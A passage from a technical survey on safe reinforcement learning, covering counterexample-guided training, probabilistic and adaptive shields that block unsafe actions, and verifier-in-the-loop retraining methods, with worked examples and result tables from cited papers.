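| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 / 0.947 | not tested | 0.775 / 0.86 |

The new method had the highest safety rate in every environment, but all four rates were below the target. MarsRover came close, at 0.775 against 0.80, while DiscreteGrid and FrozenLake8x8 missed by more than 0.2. The rates appear to be averages over all of training. Ji and Filieri report that the safety rate in DiscreteGrid rose above the target and that the agent needed no practice after the first 1,000 episodes, which fits an average of 0.572 only if the average includes the unsafe early episodes. The final policies may therefore be safer than the table suggests, but the agents still broke the safety requirement during training, which safe exploration is meant to prevent.

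The reward fell noticeably only in MarsRover, from 0.947 to 0.86, or about 9 per cent. Ji and Filieri attribute this to safer exploration, which finds the best policy more slowly. In the other three environments, the agents earned slightly more reward than plain Q-learning or DQN agents.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the conference version by Ji and Filieri, reports in its summary that the method reduced violations by an average of 40.3 per cent compared with Q-learning and DQN. The table shows that 40.3 per cent is the average relative increase in the safety rate, and that violations fell by about 29 per cent on average across the four environments. In DiscreteGrid, for example, the safety rate rose from 0.299 to 0.572, an increase of 91 per cent, while the violation rate fell from 0.701 to 0.428, a reduction of 39 per cent. The published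 gain of 29.1 per cent over QL-LCRL is also a relative increase in the safety rate, and corresponds to about 19 per cent fewer violations.

Finding a smallest counterexample is hard in theory, but merging kept the models small enough to do this on an ordinary laptop. The next table gives the solver's average time.

| Environment | Real states | Abstract states | Solver time | Counterexamples per practice phase |
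|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.08 s | 6 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 64 | 50 | 0.71 s | 11 |
| HybridGrid | infinite | 41 | 2.31 s | 19 |
| MarsRover | infinite | 149 | 3.87 s | 21 |

The times varied widely. In HybridGrid, the standard deviation was 3.94 seconds, which is larger than the average. If each time is for one counterexample, a practice phase in MarsRover took about 80 seconds of solver time. Several computers could share this work, because the program can compute counterexamples and simulate runs in parallel.

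On FrozenLake8x8, the safety rate depended little on the size of the penalty or the length of practice. It stayed between 0.404 and 0.458, with no clear trend, across penalties of −0.1, −0.5 and −1 and 20, 50 and 100 simulated episodes. Raising the threshold of the statistical test to 10 had a larger effect. It delayed practice and lowered the safety rate to between 0.368 and 0.396, slightly below that of QL-LCRL.

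### Counterexamples or just more training on failures?

None of the four experiments included an agent that replays all its recorded crashes with a penalty but uses no boxes, sub-models or solver. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the counterexamples and how much from extra training on failures.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Its agents see camera images and learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The agents train on runs simulated in this model. While an agent acts, a shield samples simulated futures and switches to a cautious backup policy if too many of them end in a violation.

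Goodall and Belardinelli compared several ways of training the policy to avoid danger. The simplest subtracts an estimate of future violations from the return. The counterexample version keeps this penalty and also multiplies the return of any imagined run that breaks the requirement by a factor that shrinks towards 0 as the run's violations add up. A high-return but unsafe run then no longer reinforces the actions that produced it. The experiment tests Ji and Filieri's idea only loosely, because a counterexample here is any failing run in the world model, not a smallest one found by a solver.

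In three tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, the counterexample version had slightly more violations than the plain penalty: 10,766 against 9,354, 30,839 against 29,720, and 14,500 against 11,423. These are averages over five runs, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all three tasks. Both versions had far fewer violations than a baseline without a shield, which had between 24,996 and 52,157. A clear difference appeared only when Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on one task from 1 to 10 million frames. The agent with the plain penalty became unstable and finished with a return of 16.60, while the counterexample version was steadier and reached 18.66.

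As of November 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of Ji and Filieri's experiments. The code is public and passed the conference's review of research software.

### The two convergence claims

Ji and Filieri make two claims about the long run. The first is that the error from boxes wrongly marking safe states as unsafe eventually falls below any chosen bound, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wishes.

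The argument uses a theorem from learning theory on how many examples are needed to learn a shape. For ten boxes in two dimensions, with 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires several hundred thousand sampled states. Ji and Filieri note that such bounds are usually much higher than the number needed in practice. The theorem also assumes that the samples are independent, whereas the states in a run depend on one another and on a policy that keeps changing. In addition, a safe gap between two hazards may keep the label "unsafe" even after the agent has passed through it, if the gap is narrower than the smallest permitted box. Practice then discourages the agent from taking a route that may be the best one, although it never completely prevents it from doing so.

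Ji and Filieri use two supporting results to address the more dangerous error, in which an unsafe state counts as safe. Exploration eventually reaches every reachable state, and the boxes cover every unsafe state that the agent has visited, so the boxes will eventually cover every reachable hazard. This may take a very long time. Suppose an agent in an environment without slipping makes a random move 10 per cent of the time and has four directions to choose from. It reaches a hazard ten specific random moves off its usual route about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. Such a hazard stays unlabelled in practice, and it becomes a real danger if the policy later changes and brings the agent closer to it.

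The second claim is that learning eventually converges to a policy that earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety requirement, if such a policy exists. Practice never rules out an action, so exploration can still find the best policy. Once the agent follows a safe policy, the test interrupts it only through occasional false alarms.

This claim applies only to the end of learning and does not limit the number of violations before then. It relies on the convergence theorem for Q-learning from the first section, but the experiments did not meet all the theorem's conditions. Two of the four used neural networks instead of tables, and Ji and Filieri list a single learning rate for each environment, as high as 0.9 in DiscreteGrid, rather than one that shrinks over time.

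The condition "if such a policy exists" can fail too. The can-collecting robot from the first section earns the most by searching on a low battery, so its best policy breaks a strict limit on flat batteries. Exploration then moves the agent towards the risky policy while practice moves it away, so the Q-values can oscillate. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the agent may settle on the risky policy in the long run. They leave it to the designer to relax the requirement or to decide whether reward or safety comes first. The requirement therefore influences learning but does not bind the agent, whereas a ban on actions, covered in the next section, does.

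### Unvisited states count as safe

The method's main limitation is that it treats the whole environment as safe at the start. It labels a state unsafe only after the agent has violated the requirement there or close enough for a box to include it. Verification-guided shielding instead treats a region as unsafe until a verifier has proved it safe. Ji and Filieri could not adopt that rule because their agent starts without a model to base a proof on, and an agent that had to avoid every unvisited state could never leave its starting position.

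Practising on counterexamples can make repeated violations less common, but it cannot prevent the first one. This may be acceptable in a simulator, or for a small robot that bumps into soft obstacles, but not where one violation destroys the machine or injures someone.

A learner can learn more from each failure by examining nearby states. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that places a region around an unsafe state, estimates the policy's violation rate there by random sampling, and subtracts that rate from the agent's reward. This penalises the policy for mistakes it would make in nearby states that the agent has never entered. Unlike an exact check, sampling is fast enough to repeat during training.

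The default for unvisited states also matters when a program uses a learned model to restrict the agent's actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of estimating such a model during exploration. The optimistic estimates treat almost all actions as safe from the start, as Ji and Filieri's boxes do. The robust estimates lead to a different kind of shielding until the first model update, after 1,000 episodes. An agent without a shield was generally less safe, even with a strong penalty in its reward. The experiments also showed a reason to leave the model incomplete, because estimating every transition accurately would require the agent to keep visiting dangerous ones that its policy rarely needs.

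## Blocking actions that lead to states marked unsafe

A shield blocks every action that leads to a state marked unsafe, whereas training an agent on counterexamples only discourages it from taking dangerous actions.

One counterexample rarely supplies enough labels for this. The cart's trace, for example, showed only one of the three actions in the earlier table that turn a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one. A shield built from traces alone would need a real or simulated crash for each action. Most shields therefore use a program that labels every state and action from a model of the environment, rather than starting from counterexamples. These shields are only as reliable as the model.

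### Before the learner or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the labels by solving a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks the next state within limits set by an abstraction. The winning region contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to a state in that region.

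Their example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres before it may close again, bringing the level to 100. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

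A preemptive shield acts before the learner and gives it a list of allowed actions at each step. At (8, 4), the cart's list would contain only braking. A post-posed shield acts after the learner and overrides unsafe choices, so if the agent proposes coasting at (8, 4), the cart brakes. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

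When the shield replaces coasting with braking, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about coasting. One option is to penalize coasting, which lowers its value without the agent having to crash but does not guarantee that the agent will stop proposing it. The other is to give coasting the reward that braking earned. The agent may then keep proposing coasting, which does no harm as long as the shield replaces it. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

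The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

These guarantees assume that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. Algorithms such as Q-learning still converge with a fixed shield, because the shield and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. This argument doesn't hold if the shield changes during training.

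### How much risk to allow

A complete ban is of little use when outcomes are random. With the cart's unreliable brakes, a shield that tolerates no risk would have to block every action. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action with the safest one available:

allow a in s if δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min over b of risk(s, b)

Here risk(s, a) is the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. A probabilistic model checker computes it without using counterexamples. The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and blocks nothing at δ = 0.

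*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) instead uses a fixed limit on the risk. The table applies both rules to the cart with unreliable brakes.

| State and action | Risk | Comparison rule, δ = 0.15 | Fixed limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4), brake | 0.024 | allowed | allowed |
| (12, 4), coast | 0.206 | blocked | allowed |
| (8, 4), brake | 0.206 | allowed | allowed |
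| (8, 4), coast | 1 | allowed | blocked |

At (12, 4), the comparison rule blocks coasting because 0.15 × 0.206 = 0.031, which exceeds 0.024. At (8, 4), it allows coasting, which makes a crash certain, because 0.15 × 1 is less than 0.206. The rule allows more risk when even the safest action is risky. Any δ above 0.206 would block coasting at (8, 4). A different problem with the fixed limit is that sometimes no action meets it. With a limit of 0.1, both actions at (8, 4) fail, and Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the less risky one, braking.

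Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The shield then computed risks over the next ten steps. During 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the win rate rose from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts it rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, because ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the agent. Computing the shield took about ten minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. If the agent stops making progress, their method can lower the limit δ slightly until the agent moves on.

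### Labels that change while the agent learns

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no model for computing risks. It can learn one from its own runs, as Ji and Filieri's agent does. Their agent uses the model for practice, but it can be used for a shield instead.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start with a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, a program arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges points in the tree whose continuations are statistically similar, which produces a small probabilistic model. A model checker derives a new shield from this model. The program keeps only information relevant to safety. In the experiments, this was the type of ground under the agent and which neighbouring cells contained pits.

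Their rule compares the probabilities of staying safe instead of the risks. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe for the next two steps is less than 0.95 times that of the safest available action. A rule of this form blocks coasting at (8, 4), because the chance of avoiding a crash is 0 for coasting and 0.794 for braking.

During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an action never tried in a given state leaves the agent's safety unchanged, so the shield allows it. In the final shield, they count the same action as a violation. Recorded crashes serve as counterexamples because the model includes only hazards encountered in earlier runs. Tappler and colleagues accept that the agent must violate the requirement before the shield can help.

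The experiments covered 24 slippery grid worlds of three kinds. In the first kind, the direct route runs beside pits. Shielding made almost no difference in the three smallest of these worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took roughly twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. Safety violations fell as these gains grew. In the second kind, where the pits were probably farther from the best route, shielding made hardly any difference. In the worlds with walls, it helped only where the learned model had fewer states than the world itself. In small worlds the model had more states than the world had cells, so using it gave no advantage.

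*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives the agent more initial knowledge, namely which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. A program counts the observed transitions and estimates a range for each probability. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent, and the designer allows 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the highest estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lowest and allows it. As more data arrive, the range narrows and the two shields increasingly make the same decisions.

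By default, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* is robust and allows actions with at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If no action meets this threshold, it allows actions within one percentage point of the safest. The method recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. In three of the five test environments, the reward dropped temporarily after updates because the policy had adapted to the old shield and had to adjust to the new one.

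In most of the environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The shield changed the final policy considerably where riskier behaviour earned more reward. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it may slip at each step. Without a shield, the final policy earned 9.57, but 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With the shield, it took the safe road and earned 5.12.

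### Cautious shields and optimistic shields

A robust shield can block an action because little is known about it, and the block then prevents the agent from trying the action and learning more. The adaptive method avoids this by having the agent pick a random action from the full set, including the blocked ones, in 5 per cent of steps. When the random choice covered only allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new ones once it had an acceptable route, and in two environments it never found better routes. Allowing blocked actions means that the limit is not absolute during training, because finding out which blocks are unnecessary involves some violations.

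Caution can even make the final policy less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. Agents found an imperfect route early and flew it often, so its estimated risk had a narrow range. Untested alternatives had wide ranges. Because the robust shield assumed the worst case in each range, it kept agents on the known route even when a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield lets the agent try the alternatives until the data show they are dangerous, so it permits violations early on.

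The trade-off was sharpest in a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Later checkpoints give more reward and are riskier to reach.

| Shield | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, looking 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
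| Adaptive, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a 100-step horizon, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but the policy earned less than half as much reward because the shield had to learn the probabilities. A shorter horizon recovered the reward because the shield did not account for later risks.

The effect of recomputing the shield more often depended on the task. In the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut unsafe episodes from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In a task where the agent must walk around a predator, the same change raised unsafe episodes from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent and lowered the reward from 6.06 to −10.74. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* proposes, as future work, starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually.

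### Keeping the total risk below a limit

A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues show this with a small model that can represent a robot's journey. The robot passes two junctions and then a final stretch where it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. At each junction it can take a shortcut, which adds a 0.1 chance of failure, or a detour, which adds none. The total risk must not exceed 0.2. Taking one shortcut gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and taking both gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Jansen and colleagues' rule allows each shortcut for any δ up to about 0.52, so the robot can take both and exceed the limit.

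A shield could record the first shortcut and block the second, but memory does not solve the problem in general. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes a failure, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both fails every time. When the agent proposes the dangerous action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it in both rooms lets the risk exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues use this case to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both guarantee the limit in every environment and avoid interfering with any safe policy.

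They then define shields that give up part of one goal. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run did not go. It never interferes with a safe policy, but does not guarantee that the limit is met. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those places. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in experiments it allowed the agent no more freedom than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

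A third construction starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. After each episode, it adds a proposal to the allowed set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. In the two-room example, the shield allows whichever dangerous action the agent proposes first and keeps blocking the other. The update has to wait until the episode ends, because otherwise each run would unlock the dangerous action in whichever room it reached, and every run could fail. In experiments, this shield kept its guarantee and was significantly more permissive than the alternatives, but it may need a large record of proposals, and it assumes that the model is known.

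*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that guarantees a limit on risk when the probabilities are unknown. The shield gives the agent a risk budget, and the agent must specify how to divide this budget among the possible next states. The shield allows a choice only if the expected budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the estimated ranges, is no higher than the current budget. In the two rooms, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. This avoids the dilemma because the agent commits to the division before it enters a room.

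The agent may also choose at random between actions. Suppose the cart at (12, 4) has a budget of 0.1. Braking needs 0.024 and coasting needs 0.206, so the agent may coast up to about 42 per cent of the time. These figures assume the brakes are known to fail one time in ten. If an engineer has only seen 2 failures in 20 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. At 32 per cent, even constant braking carries a risk of 0.27, so no shield can meet the limit. With 20 failures in 200 attempts, the interval runs from 6 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, braking needs 0.057, and the agent may coast about 17 per cent of the time.

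Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect these samples in a simulator before learning starts, so the labels do not change while the agent learns. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. In one slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest sample sizes were too small to build a shield. Whenever a shield could be built, the measured safety met the target, and as the number of samples increased, rewards approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the safety target with small and moderate samples, although its agents often earned high rewards. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the measurements.

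### A verifier inside the learning loop

The methods described so far compute a table of labels for a finite model. Robots with continuous states and actions have no such table, and checking the policy network after every update would take too long. Three methods reduce the computation by checking something simpler than the network.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, which pairs the network with a short program that a verifier can check. For the cart, the program could be "always brake", with the proven condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 from the earlier section. At each step, a worst-case model of the environment predicts where the network's action could lead. If the condition holds everywhere it could lead, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it takes the program's action. REVEL then fits a new program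 to the improved behaviour, and this program also needs a proof. The learner uses proofs but receives no counterexamples. The designer must supply the worst-case model.

SPICE, from Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2023) in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, learns the model from data and works backward from the safety requirement to a condition on the next few actions. Let the cart choose any change of speed between −1 and 1, and call the next four changes a₁ to a₄. From (8, 4), the cart stays off the wall for four steps only if

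4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ + a₄ ≤ −8

Full braking in the last three steps contributes −6, so a₁ must be −½ or lower. If the network outputs a₁ = 0 (coasting), SPICE replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition, a₁ = −½. Unlike a counterexample, the calculation gives a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, and it needs no failing run. However, it covers only the steps within its horizon. With a three-step horizon, it would allow a₁ = −⅓, and the cart would reach the wall still moving at about 1.7 metres per step. In tests on continuous control tasks, SPICE had fewer violations than earlier safe-learning methods and earned comparable rewards.

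*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) presents VELM, which learns the environment's behaviour as explicit formulas. VELM trains a network inside this learned model and derives a simpler controller from the network. A verifier then computes the set of states the controller can reach. If any of these states are unsafe, VELM adjusts the controller and checks again. Once the check succeeds, a shield keeps the real agent within the verified region. Wang and Zhu report significantly fewer violations than with earlier methods, without a loss of reward.

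Of the three, VELM comes closest to learning from counterexamples, since an overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe region shows where the controller may fail. But VELM uses the overlap only to correct the controller and does not store it as a label. SPICE and VELM both depend on a learned model, so a violation can still occur in the real environment despite a proof if the model's error is larger than the method assumes.

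## Retraining a policy on the failures a verifier found

An engineer can retrain a policy instead of shielding it for as long as the agent runs. A verifier checks the policy, a training program adjusts it using the counterexamples, and the verifier checks it again. If this loop succeeds, it ends with a proof that the policy is safe, and the agent can then act without a shield within the model and horizon that the proof covers.

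A learning algorithm uses rewards, a loss function or the episodes it experiences, so an engineer has to turn a counterexample into one of these before the algorithm can learn from it.

### Failures that demonstrations leave out

In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations rather than from a given reward. The algorithm infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well, then trains a policy to maximise it. Experts rarely demonstrate failures, so *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses counterexamples to show the agent what to avoid.

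In one example of the problem, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and 20 per cent of its moves are random. The expert's policy has a 24.6 per cent probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. About 2,460 of the 10,000 demonstrations should therefore have failed, but none did, so they must have been selected from successful runs. The program inferred a high reward for the goal but gave the unsafe cells about the same reward as their neighbours. The learned policy had an 82.6 per cent probability of entering an unsafe cell.

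The program assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to certain cells. The expected features μ of a policy are the discounted totals that it collects on average. Ordinary apprenticeship learning looks for weights ω under which the expert beats the learner's earlier policies by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats. Zhou and Li add a term that also separates safe policies from counterexamples:

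maximise over ω: k · ω·(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k) · ω·(μ_π − μ_cex)

Here μ_E belongs to the expert, μ_π to a policy that has passed the safety check, and μ_cex to the failing runs in a counterexample. The weight vector must have length at most 1. If there are several safe policies or counterexamples, the program uses the least favourable ones.

Suppose there are two features, closeness to the goal and closeness to a hazard. The expert collects (8, 0), the only safe policy so far stands still and collects (0, 0), and the failing runs collect (2, 4). With k = 1, the best weights are (1, 0), so the hazard does not affect the reward. With k = 0.5, the best weights are proportional to 0.5 · (8, 0) + 0.5 · (−2, −4) = (3, −2), or (0.83, −0.55) when scaled to length 1. Coming close to the hazard now lowers the reward, although no demonstration included it.

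The program starts with k = 1 and checks each new policy with a probabilistic model checker. If the policy fails, the program stores the counterexample and, in the experiments, moves k halfway towards a lower bound that starts at 0. If the policy passes, the program saves it, makes the current k the lower bound and tries k = 1 again. The first failure lowers k to 0.5, and if the policy trained at 0.5 passes, the next failure lowers k only to 0.75. The search stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or when k is too close to the lower bound, in which case the program returns the saved policy closest to the expert. The designer has to supply one safe policy at the start, but it doesn't have to do the task and can simply never leave the first cell. The program therefore never returns a policy that failed the check.

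On the grid, a risk limit of 20 per cent gave a policy with a risk of 19.0 per cent, and a limit of 5 per cent gave one with a risk of 4.2 per cent. Zhou and Li also tested the method on the cart and pole. Their safety rule forbids the pole from leaning more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side.

| Policy | Risk of a violation | Average steps balanced, out of 200 |
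|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall at once, so the cart never gets far from the centre. In a second task, a car had to climb a hill within 66 steps without speeding near the edges. With a risk limit of 50 per cent, the risk fell from 69.2 to 47.2 per cent and the climb took 55 steps instead of 54. With a limit of 20 per cent, the car never reached the top.

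Zhou and Li treated the real dynamics as unknown, so they calculated the risks in both tasks using models built from sampled data. The guarantee therefore covers only the models, and the real risk could be higher.

### Changing the states, the reward or the loss

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applies abstraction refinement to learning by using counterexamples to make its model finer before training resumes. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The network picks one action for the whole box, so a model checker can check the finite system of boxes without analysing the network. When a requirement fails in a box, the program halves that box, but only along the quantities that the requirement mentions. For example, if a requirement about position fails in a box with positions from 0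 to 0.2, the new boxes cover 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and the speed range stays the same. After more training, the network can choose a different action in each half.

Clarke and colleagues tested whether a counterexample was real before they refined the model. Jin and colleagues skip this test, because a box does not show which real start state led to the failure, and they accept extra rounds of training as a result. On six control tasks, their method proved that the network met the requirement in all 16 combinations of network and requirement. For networks trained in the usual way, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved eight combinations, returned "unknown" on two and did not support the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the unproved cases. The two groups of networks differ in both the refinement and how they read states, so the results do not show how much the counterexamples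 contributed.

A check of this kind can take a long time and yield little information for training. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, criticize several loops for this, including that of Jin and colleagues. They use the verifier to measure how far a policy is from passing. Their program varies a number in the requirement and searches for the breakpoint where the verdict changes. Suppose a network's output should be above 0 for every positive input. The verifier might at first prove only that the output is above −5, and after more training that it is above −2, so the gap has shrunk from 5 to 2.

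During training, the program then penalises each violation according to its distance from the nearest state in which the requirement holds, scaled by the network's sensitivity to each input. Small violations therefore receive smaller penalties than large ones, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both. Yang and colleagues report that their method earned higher rewards and satisfied the requirements better than Jin and colleagues' method on six control tasks.

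The verifier's bounds can also enter the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train a policy to be safe for one step, then two, and so on up to a target horizon. In each phase, the verifier computes the box of states that the agent could reach from each piece of the start region. If the agent must avoid positions between a and b, a box from x_low to x_high adds this penalty:

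max(x_high − a, 0) · max(b − x_low, 0)

For a forbidden zone from 4 to 5 metres, a box from 3.8 to 4.3 metres gets a penalty of (4.3 − 4) × (5 − 3.8) = 0.36, and a box from 3.5 to 3.9 metres gets none. The environment model is a neural network, so training can follow the gradient of the penalty back through every step to the policy. A buffer stores start regions whose boxes come close to the forbidden zone. Later phases train on these regions again so that the policy stays safe at earlier steps while it learns to be safe at later ones.

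The penalty applies to everything that the verifier cannot prove safe. A box may overlap the unsafe zone only because the bounds are loose, in which case training changes the policy even though it would never have entered the zone. This still helps Wu and colleagues because the policy becomes easier to verify. If one policy cannot be verified from every start state, they keep it for the states where it passes and train another for the rest. Across five driving and drone tasks, they proved safety for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods.

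### Training with a critic or a model checker

Boetius and Leue describe how to repair a policy given a list of start states from which it fails. The obvious approach, simulating the run from each start state and adjusting the network until the run is safe, is slow because every adjustment requires new simulations. The gradients can also explode because the run applies the policy repeatedly. If each step multiplied the effect of a small change by 1.5, the effect would be more than 600 million times as large after 50 steps.

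They therefore train the safety critic mentioned earlier to predict V_π(s₀), which is negative exactly when the run from s₀ contains a violation. The procedure alternates between two updates:

1. Train the critic on recorded runs, on the condition that its prediction is below 0 for every listed start state from which the policy currently fails.
2. Train the policy for the highest return, on the condition that the critic's prediction is at least 0 for every listed start state.

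The cart example shows why the critic needs its own repair. Under the 5-metre policy, V_π(12, 4) is −1. If the critic predicts 0.5 instead, the condition on the policy already holds, so the second update does not change the policy. Once the first update has pushed the prediction below 0, the second has to change the policy, for example by making the cart brake earlier. The new policy may still crash if the critic's prediction for it is wrong, so the program simulates the listed starts again and repeats both updates until none of them fails. It searches for new counterexamples only after that. Boetius and Leue did not test this procedure, and a later section discusses whether such loops end.

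A model checker can also replace the human expert in learning from demonstrations. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) trained agents with Q-learning on Frozen Lake, the grid of slippery ice with holes. At intervals, a model checker tests whether the policy of taking the highest-valued action in each state reaches the goal from every start. If it doesn't, their program adds the counterexample to the training data as an expert's run. A second, probabilistic model checker computes the chance of reaching the goal on slippery ice, and training can stop once that chance is high enough.

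An agent that copied a failing run would repeat the failure. The workshop paper describes the counterexample as both a violation of the requirement and an expert's run, but does not explain how it can be both. One solution would be to have the model checker try to prove that no route to the goal exists. Any counterexample would then be a route to the goal, which the agent could usefully copy.

On grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, agents without the model checker almost never reached the goal, while agents with it did so much more often, especially when the ice was less slippery. This is weak evidence for verification in particular, because the agents without the model checker had no teacher, and a simple route planner with the same map might have helped just as much. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to neural networks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal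 Verification*. They report up to 70 per cent fewer training episodes on Frozen Lake and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

### Starting episodes where the proof failed

VESPA, a method by König and colleagues, fine-tunes decision-tree policies using the verifier described earlier. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm with the same reward and loss function, but changes where training episodes begin.

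They first tested how well ordinary episodes reveal failures. They picked six trees with an average return of at least 490 on CartPole, where the maximum is 500. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so the reward fully covers the safety requirement. The verifier proved all six trees safe for 10 steps, the horizon of an earlier study, but none for 200. One tree failed before step 200 from only 12 of 100 million randomly drawn start states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would reveal a failure about once in 8,000 tries. Such rare failures barely change the average return.

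Training can miss rare failures, just as testing can. One round of fine-tuning in VESPA has 100,000 steps, enough for 500 episodes of 200 steps. If every episode began in the normal start region, about one round in 17,000 would include a failure as rare as this one.

A round of VESPA has four steps:

1. **Verification.** The verifier returns either a proof for 200 steps or a box that extends beyond the safe set.
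2. **Tracing back.** The program takes only the part of the box that lies outside the safe set. It applies the environment's equations in reverse, using the recorded actions from the latest to the earliest. On CartPole it goes back ten steps and arrives at a counterexample region.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The tree trains with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Some episodes start in counterexample regions and the others in the normal start region.
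4. **Re-verification.** The verifier checks the new tree. On CartPole, the program keeps it only if the verifier proves at least as many steps safe as before. Otherwise it discards the tree and fine-tunes the old one again with different random numbers.

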